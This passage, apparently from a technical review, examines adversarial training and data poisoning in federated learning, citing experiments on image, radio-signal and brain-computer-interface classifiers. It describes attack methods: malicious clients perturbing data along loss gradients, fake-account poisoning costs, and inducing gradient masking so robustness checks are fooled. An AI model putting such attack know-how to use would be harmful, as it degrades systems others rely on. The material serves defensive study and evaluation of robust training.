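Adversarial training works because each clean image lies within the perturbation budget of its perturbed version. A model that learns to give the same label to every image within that budget should also label the clean image correctly. Huang and colleagues count the drop in accuracy from about 95% to 85% as partial protection, but some of that drop would occur on clean data too, since adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. The reduction can be large. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy was 76.13% after ordinary training and 47.91% after adversarial training.

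Compression might also remove some of the perturbation, because formats such as JPEG discard fine detail. But Gaussian smoothing, which removes fine detail too, raised accuracy on adversarial poison to only 11.94%.

A data owner can try to design noise that withstands adversarial training. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) observes that error-minimizing noise makes the loss low for the published image, but that a further adversarial perturbation can raise it again. Adversarial training adds such perturbations, so the model still learns something from the image. The paper therefore proposes noise that keeps the loss low even after such a perturbation, which adds a third level to the optimization.

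The victim still has the advantage of moving second. The owner can't change copies of the images that others have already downloaded, while the victim can wait for a better training method, so protection that works today may fail later.

### Perturbed data in a federation

A federated server can't look for altered images, because the data stay with the clients. A malicious client also has an advantage over someone who poisons a central dataset, because it can recompute its perturbations from each new set of global weights instead of predicting the whole course of training.

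But averaging dilutes a malicious client's influence. Suppose ten clients have equal amounts of data, nine honest ones return a weight of 0.9, and the malicious one returns 1.9. The average is 1.0. With 999 honest clients instead of nine, the average would be 0.901.

Wang, Sahay and Brinton (2023), in *How Potent are Evasion Attacks for Poisoning Federated Learning-Based Signal Classifiers?*, tested such an attack on a model that identifies how a radio signal encodes information. Ten devices shared 45,000 training signals of ten types. After 25 normal rounds, some of the devices began to do the following in each round:

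1. Receive the global weights $w_t$.
2. Perturb every local signal by a step of fixed $L_2$ length along the gradient,

$$\delta = \sqrt{P}\; \frac{\nabla_x \ell(x, y; w_t)}{\|\nabla_x \ell(x, y; w_t)\|_2},$$

where $P$ limits the perturbation's power.

3. Train on the perturbed signals with their correct labels, and send the result to the server as usual.

The final model lost roughly the following amounts of accuracy, apparently in percentage points:

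| Data and perturbation | One malicious device in ten | Three in ten |
|---|---|---|
| IID, higher power | 11 | 31 |
| IID, lower power | 8 | 23 |
| Non-IID, higher power | 5 | 17 |
| Non-IID, lower power | 4 | 12 |

With three malicious devices, IID data and the higher power, random noise lowered accuracy by about 14 points and swapping labels by about 5, so the gradient made a real difference. The attack did less damage with non-IID data because each device had only three types of signal and could mainly affect those. Raj P V and colleagues (2026) call poisoning with correctly labeled examples unfeasible in non-IID settings, but the 17-point loss suggests that this is too strong, at least for attacks on overall accuracy.

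The perturbations were much larger than the paper's word "imperceptible" suggests. The signals had ten times the power of the background noise (10 dB), and the stronger perturbation had about 6.5 times the noise power (8.1 dB), or about 65% of the signal's power. Its $L_2$ length was therefore about 80% of the signal's. By comparison, changing every value of a mid-gray image by 8/255 gives a perturbation about 6% as long as the image. The weaker perturbation still had 47% of the signal's power. The results show that a client can do harm with correctly labeled data, but they give little evidence about small perturbations.

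The attack did less damage in larger networks. Four malicious devices lowered accuracy by more than 30 points in a network of 10 devices and by about 10 points in a network of 25. With non-IID data, the drop in accuracy shrank from about 22 points to 2, a bigger change than the smaller share of malicious devices would explain.

### What share of clients could be malicious?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that research on poisoning federated models assumes far too many malicious clients. Earlier work on attacks that lower overall accuracy assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic for attackers who alter only the data on a device, and at most 0.01% for those who break into the device and change its updates.

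At those shares, with plain averaging, they measured these accuracies:

| Dataset | No attack | Altered data, 0.1% of clients | Altered updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

With existing defenses, accuracy usually fell by less than one percentage point even when 1% of clients were malicious. Limiting how much data each client can contribute is a simple defense against altered data, since FedAvg gives more weight to clients with more examples.

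The attacks on data in these tests swapped labels instead of adding small perturbations. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that an attacker who can only alter data doesn't see the global model, and so can't adapt to it. They dismiss the kind of attack that Wang and colleagues tested, arguing that anyone able to read the weights on a device would alter the update directly and do more damage. This argument is good in the case of phone apps but weaker where participants receive the weights openly and the server checks their updates, because training honestly on altered data may produce a less suspicious update.

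The low shares also depend on the operator keeping out fake accounts. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) estimates the cost of attacking a federation of 3,400 clients that limits the size of each update. Compromising 170 real clients (5%) would cost $17,000 and reduce accuracy by 3.03 points, while adding 179 fake clients (also about 5%) would cost $179 and reduce it by 1.44 points. Adding 1,458 fake clients (30%) would cost $1,458 and reduce it by 17.04 points. At the same price of $1 per fake account, an attacker would need about 53 million accounts, costing $53 million, to reach 5% of an app with a billion genuine users, and the operator would probably notice long before then.

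The size of the federation matters more than any single estimate of a realistic percentage of malicious participants. In Wang and colleagues' tests with IID data, accuracy fell by about one point for each percent of malicious devices, so 0.1% would reduce it by about 0.1 points if that pattern continued. In a consortium of ten, one dishonest member is already 10%. Shejwalkar and colleagues found altered data completely ineffective in federations of organizations. That finding doesn't rule out damage from perturbations computed on the current model, because swapping labels was also the weakest attack in Wang and colleagues' comparison.

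## Training on adversarial examples as a defense

Adversarial training, the main defense against evasion attacks, closely resembles the poisoning attack in Wang, Sahay and Brinton's radio experiment. Both train the model on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. In adversarial training, however, the defender keeps the perturbations small, recomputes them at every training step and applies them across the whole training set, so the model learns to classify such inputs correctly. Like the attack, but to a lesser degree, adversarial training usually makes the model less accurate on unaltered inputs.

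### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the data as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed lowering the average loss after the worst perturbation that the budget allows:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(x + \delta, y; w)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an evasion attack, and the outer minimum is training. One training step works as follows:

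1. Take a batch of examples and choose a random starting point within the budget around each.
2. Run PGD against the current weights to get the perturbed inputs $x'$.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_w \ell(x', y; w)$, using the correct labels.
4. Update the weights and discard the perturbed inputs.

Take the two-feature classifier again, with the positive example $(0.3, 0.2)$, which an attack with a budget of 0.15 moves to $(0.15, 0.35)$. The table compares one ordinary training step with one adversarial step, both of size 1:

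| | Weights | Score without attack | Score under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | (2, −1) | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| After an ordinary step | (2.12, −0.92) | 0.452 | −0.004 |
| After an adversarial step | (2.08, −0.82) | 0.459 | 0.024 |

Only the adversarial training step makes the example safe from the attack. The worst attack lowers a linear model's score by $\epsilon \|w\|_1$. The ordinary training step raises $\|w\|_1$ from 3 to 3.04, while the adversarial step lowers it to 2.90.

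Step 3 treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes with the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies treating it as fixed when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Deep networks with ReLUs meet neither condition, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in experiments by Mądry and colleagues.

They also checked whether PGD comes close to the true maximum. PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around the same image ended in many different places, but with nearly equal losses. They conjectured that a model that resists PGD resists any attack that relies only on gradients. This conjecture has held up fairly well, since AutoAttack did only slightly better than PGD against the defended models in Reznik and colleagues' ImageNet tests.

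### What the defense costs

Training against a 10-step attack takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch, 10 of each for the attack and one for the weight update. Ordinary training takes one of each, so a model that would normally train in a day needs about 11 days. Perturbing only half of each batch reduces the average to six of each. Perturbing the whole batch with FGSM, which takes one step, reduces it to two, but the network may then overfit to the attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM and a large perturbation budget, their networks learned to recognize the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces, but did poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness to PGD. With a small budget, the loss is often close to linear within the permitted region, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and works reasonably well for training.

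A network can also overfit to its training images. Late in adversarial training, robust accuracy often falls on new images while it keeps rising on the training images, so developers commonly keep the version that was most accurate under attack on images held out from training.

Robustness also requires a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small digit classifiers against PGD, the classifiers ended up giving every image the same label, even though they could learn the task with ordinary training. This is a problem for federated learning on phones, where limited memory and computing power make small models more practical.

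Their main CIFAR-10 model was a wide ResNet, which they trained with seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Model used to compute the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The defended model itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The defended model itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The defended model itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separate defended copy | 64.2% |
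| PGD, 7 steps | A copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The same design reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images after ordinary training, so the defense lowered that accuracy by about 8 points. The account by Ilyas and colleagues would explain the drop, because adversarial training discourages the model from using accurate but non-robust features.

Adversarial training now reduces accuracy on unaltered images less than it did in 2017. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench is more accurate on those images than the 2017 model and far more robust. It is a much larger network, and its developers added synthetic pictures from an image generator to the real training images. Extra data help because the model has to label a whole region around each example correctly, which is hard to learn from few examples. Developers can also add real pictures from other collections and label them with an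 ordinary classifier.

The protection applies mainly to the attack the developers trained against. Mądry and colleagues' digit classifier, trained with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.3, lost accuracy sharply when attacks went slightly over that limit. They also reported considerable resistance to $L_2$ attacks, but that finding is doubtful because Square Attack later revealed gradient masking in a digit classifier with the same kind of training.

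### Randomized smoothing

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better attack might always succeed. Randomized smoothing does give one. The classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, labels each copy, and returns the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the most common label has a probability of at least $p > 1/2$, no perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

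$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. This holds even against an attacker who has the weights.

The guaranteed region is small. An $L_2$ change of 0.32, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 1.5 brightness steps, compared with the 8 that researchers usually allow. More noise can widen the radius, but it also makes the copies harder to classify. The defender estimates $p$ from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty. Each prediction may also take thousands of forward passes, which would be a heavy load for a phone. Chen, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021), whom Kim and colleagues cite, have nevertheless applied smoothing to federated models.

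### Adversarial training in a federation

In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) moved adversarial training to the clients. Each client receives the global weights, perturbs some of its own examples against its current local model, trains on the mix of clean and perturbed examples, and returns its update. The server averages the updates as usual and never receives the perturbed data.

Their first tests were deliberately easy. Fifty-one clients held equal shares of the data, and all of them took part in every round:

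| Dataset and $L_\infty$ budget | Centralized: no attack / PGD | Federated: no attack / PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 | 99.15% / 92.76% | 99.09% / 90.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 0.15 | 89.33% / 80.35% | 88.67% / 69.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.20% / 38.58% | 70.29% / 35.59% |

A more realistic test used characters from 3,500 writers, with each writer as one client. Three clients took part in each round, and each made one pass over their data, so 2,500 rounds amounted to about two passes over the whole dataset. Training failed to converge when the clients perturbed half or all of their examples, but it converged when they perturbed 10% for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that. The final model correctly classified 72.28% of unaltered characters and 33.69% of adversarial ones. The corresponding accuracies were 82.61% and 0% for ordinary FedAvg, and 82.11% and 37.21%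 for centralized adversarial training.

Centralized training on these characters also failed to converge without the gradual start, so federation wasn't the only cause of the trouble. But trying many schedules is harder for a federated operator than for a central developer, because the operator can't see the data and has to ask the clients to repeat the work. The robust accuracies are probably also too high. When Zizzo and colleagues repeated the attack with 100 steps and 40 restarts, robust accuracy on this dataset fell by a further 10% to 20%, and they could not explain the drop.

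Non-IID data may cause another problem. A client with mostly images of cats and dogs computes perturbations that fool its local model, but these may not fool the average of all the clients' models.

Malicious clients can also remove much of the robustness during training while reducing ordinary accuracy far less, so an operator who monitored only ordinary accuracy would miss most of the damage. Zizzo and colleagues tested the trimmed mean, which averages only the values near the median for each weight. When 24 of 51 clients sent updates designed to stay close to the honest ones, accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.03% to 93.98%, while robust accuracy fell from 92.82% to 46.20%.

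Their attack on Krum, a rule that picks the one update closest to its neighbors, was harder to notice. The malicious clients used defensive distillation to introduce gradient masking into the global model. The model's robust accuracy was then 81.99% under standard PGD, but only 0.29% under an attack that first rescaled the logits. Almost half the clients were malicious in these tests, which is unrealistic for a large app. Even so, an operator should test the global model with attacks that work despite gradient masking.

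### Sharing robustness with weak devices

An old phone may be able to train a model normally but not to run seven or ten attack steps on every batch. In *Federated Robustness Propagation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2021) have stronger devices run these steps and share part of the result with weaker ones.

Their method uses batch normalization. A network with this feature subtracts the mean from each layer's activity and divides by its standard deviation. Perturbed images shift these statistics inside the network, even when they look unchanged to a person, so the method keeps one set for clean inputs and another for perturbed ones. It then proceeds as follows:

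1. Strong devices train adversarially and upload both sets of statistics.
2. Weak devices can measure only the clean set. The server estimates the missing set by averaging those of the strong devices, giving more weight to devices whose clean statistics are similar.
3. Each weak device trains on its unaltered images with both sets and keeps the borrowed one fixed.

The weighting strongly favors devices with higher similarity scores. If two strong devices score 0.98 and 0.95, their weights are in the ratio $e^{0.98/0.01} : e^{0.95/0.01}$, or about 20 to 1, so the first supplies 95% of the estimate. Step 3 roughly doubles a weak device's computation, whereas the 7-step adversarial training in these experiments would have increased it about eightfold.

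Hong and colleagues divided digit images from five sources among 50 users and attacked each user's model directly, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. When every user trained adversarially, robust accuracy was 62.0%. When only a fifth did, their method reached 55.8%, compared with about 43% for plain federated adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, the figures were 48.3% and 32.9%, so the advantage doesn't depend on a weak test. According to the paper's table, their method used 39% of the computation needed when every user trained adversarially, although the figure given in the text is less than 33%.

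Robustness spreads less well between very different kinds of data. On a dataset that includes photographs, sketches and clip art, robust accuracy was 35.7% when all users trained adversarially, 28.1% when a fifth did, and 26.4% when only users with photographs did. The shared statistics may reveal something about the strong devices' data, so Hong and colleagues suggest adding noise to the statistics.

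This method addresses the shortage of computing power, but it does little to protect against attackers inside the federation. Clients still share all the weights outside the normalization layers, so each one holds most of every other client's model.

### Attackers inside a defended federation

Kim and colleagues tested whether adversarial training protects clients from one another. Each client perturbed half of its data with 10 PGD steps. In their own method, pFedDef, clients do this while training the three shared components of a personalized model, and devices with spare capacity perturb extra data to make up for weaker ones. Here are the accuracies with the defense, under the same attacks as in their undefended tests:

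| Dataset | Adversarial training with | No attack | Internal attack | External attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| CIFAR-10 | Personalized (pFedDef) | 66% | 48% | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | Local data only | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| CelebA | FedAvg | 78% | 18% | 69% |
| CelebA | Personalized (pFedDef) | 78% | 35% | 61% |
| CelebA | Local data only | 58% | 35% | 37% |
| Fake News | FedAvg | 61% | 0% | 61% |
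| Fake News | Personalized (pFedDef) | 79% | 52% | 53% |
| Fake News | Local data only | 79% | 48% | 40% |
| CIFAR-100 | FedAvg | 37% | 7% | 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | Personalized (pFedDef) | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| CIFAR-100 | Local data only | 26% | 7% | 9% |

With federated adversarial training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 80% to 77% under an outsider's attack, but to 30% under an insider's. Part of that gap probably comes from the outsider's choice of substitute. Kim and colleagues describe the substitute as a separate FedAvg model with a different random seed, and nothing in the paper indicates that they trained it adversarially. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, an attack built on an undefended copy lowered accuracy by about 1 point, while one built on a defended copy lowered it by 23. An outsider who trained their own substitute adversarially would probably do much more damage, which would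 shrink the insider's advantage.

The results for insider attacks are more informative, because under FedAvg the insider has the victim's exact defended model. On CIFAR-10, personalization raised accuracy against insiders from 30% to 48% but lowered accuracy without an attack from 80% to 66%. By the same calculation as for the undefended models, personalization gives higher overall accuracy only if more than about 44% of a client's inputs are adversarial examples from other clients. On CelebA, personalization improved robustness to insiders without lowering accuracy on clean inputs.

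Adversarial training also seems to make the personalized models differ more from each other. Along adversarial directions, the average distance between two clients' decision boundaries rose from 4.5 to 32.7. This may be why cooperation between attacking clients, which made attacks more effective on undefended personalized models, helped little against pFedDef. But the cooperating attackers only averaged their perturbations. The researchers didn't test an attacker who had the victim's mixing weights, or one who optimized one perturbation to work against many possible mixtures.

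Federated adversarial training, followed by each client tuning the model on its own data, is simpler than pFedDef and may work nearly as well. It reached similar robustness against insiders, though too much tuning lowered accuracy on unaltered images. The gains from pFedDef itself leveled off once clients perturbed about 30% of their data with five steps, so it could need much less computation than perturbing every example with ten steps.

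### A 2026 defense and the limits of transfer tests

Xiong and colleagues combined federated adversarial training with a filter on the input. The filter uses the singular value decomposition, which writes an image as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength:

$$x = U \Sigma V^\top \quad \longrightarrow \quad U(\Sigma \odot M)V^\top.$$

The mask $M$ multiplies each strength in $\Sigma$ by a number that the client learns during training. If an image has strengths of 10, 2 and 0.5, a mask of 1, 0.9 and 0.2 changes them to 10, 1.8 and 0.1. This is meant to weaken patterns that attackers can exploit while keeping those that identify the object.

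The researchers compared this defense with plain federated adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The attack was VMIFGSM, which uses momentum and gradients from nearby points to improve transfer:

| Client data | Network | No attack: plain / with filter | VMIFGSM: plain / with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID | VGG11 | 93.53% / 92.62% | 81.57% / 83.26% |
| IID | WideResNet-28-10 | 85.97% / 86.40% | 80.57% / 83.93% |
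| Non-IID | VGG11 | 86.14% / 83.56% | 47.52% / 52.58% |
| Non-IID | WideResNet-28-10 | 74.50% / 77.49% | 47.47% / 56.73% |

The filter improved accuracy under attack in every case, and by more with non-IID data. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the defended models were much weaker. With VGG11 and IID data, the filter raised accuracy under this attack from 43.13% to 48.71%, but with non-IID data only from 27.64% to 28.95%.

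Each attack used one client's local model to fool another's, so none of these figures measures white-box robustness. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, a defended model's accuracy was 14 points higher against a 7-step attack computed on another defended model than against the same attack computed on the model itself.

The IID figures would also be hard to believe as white-box results. An accuracy of 83.26% would beat the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench by almost 10 points at the same perturbation budget, with a much smaller network. When Li and colleagues attacked a federated, adversarially trained ResNet50 directly, its accuracy was 39.11%. The setups differ, but the comparison shows that ranking transfer and white-box results together would be misleading.

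Xiong and colleagues don't say whether the attacker's substitute model was adversarially trained. An undefended substitute would help explain accuracies above 80%. But a client who took part in the defended training would have a defended local model that started from the same weights as the victim's. With IID data, crafting examples on that model should be close to a white-box attack on the victim, though differences between the clients' filters might reduce transfer. Settling this would require attacking the victim's complete model, including its filter. Gradients through the decomposition can become unstable when two strengths are nearly equal, so a careful test would also need to rule out gradient masking.

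It is also unclear how differences between clients affect the defense. Different data should make attacks harder to transfer, but in these tests accuracy under attack fell by about 30 points when the data became non-IID, probably because adversarial training was weaker. Kim and colleagues saw the opposite trend. In their tests, models trained with plain federated adversarial training became less robust to insiders as the clients' data became more alike.

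### An application to brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface can let a person control a device by imagining a movement, which a classifier recognizes from electrical activity measured at the scalp. Federated learning is attractive here because the recordings are sensitive and each person has few of them. In *SAFE*, Jia, Chen and Wu (2026) treated each person as a client and a trusted institution, such as a hospital, as the server. They tested the model on someone who had not taken part in training.

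They chose FGSM for adversarial training because clients may have little computing power. One-step training is least likely to fail when the perturbation is small, and here it was 3% of the signal's standard deviation. They also normalized each layer with statistics from the current batch. To make the model tolerate small changes to its weights, they briefly shifted the weights in a direction that raises the loss and computed the update at the shifted weights. Each batch takes about three forward and backward passes instead of one.

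These are the results for a task with six imagined movements, where guessing would give about 17%. The scores are balanced accuracies, which give each class equal weight:

| Training | No attack | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 35.53% | 10.28% | 26.20% |
| FedAvg with adversarial training | 26.11% | 20.27% | 25.51% |
| FedAvg with batch-specific normalization | 42.27% | 12.94% | 40.85% |
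| Adversarial training and normalization | 40.71% | 25.04% | 40.09% |
| All three components | 41.86% | 27.75% | 41.32% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy without an attack by 9 points when used alone, but by only about 1.6 points when the normalization was already in place. The loss in accuracy therefore depended heavily on how well the model handled differences between people. The complete method also helped on an easier two-class task, where it raised accuracy from 67.04% to 75.11% under white-box attacks and from 77.15% to 81.62% without an attack.

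The six-movement decoder is still far from secure, since 27.75% accuracy is only 11 percentage points better than guessing. The white-box tests included PGD and AutoAttack, so they would have revealed overfitting to FGSM. The tests applied the perturbations directly to the recorded signals, but a real attacker would first need a way to alter the signal between the scalp and the classifier.
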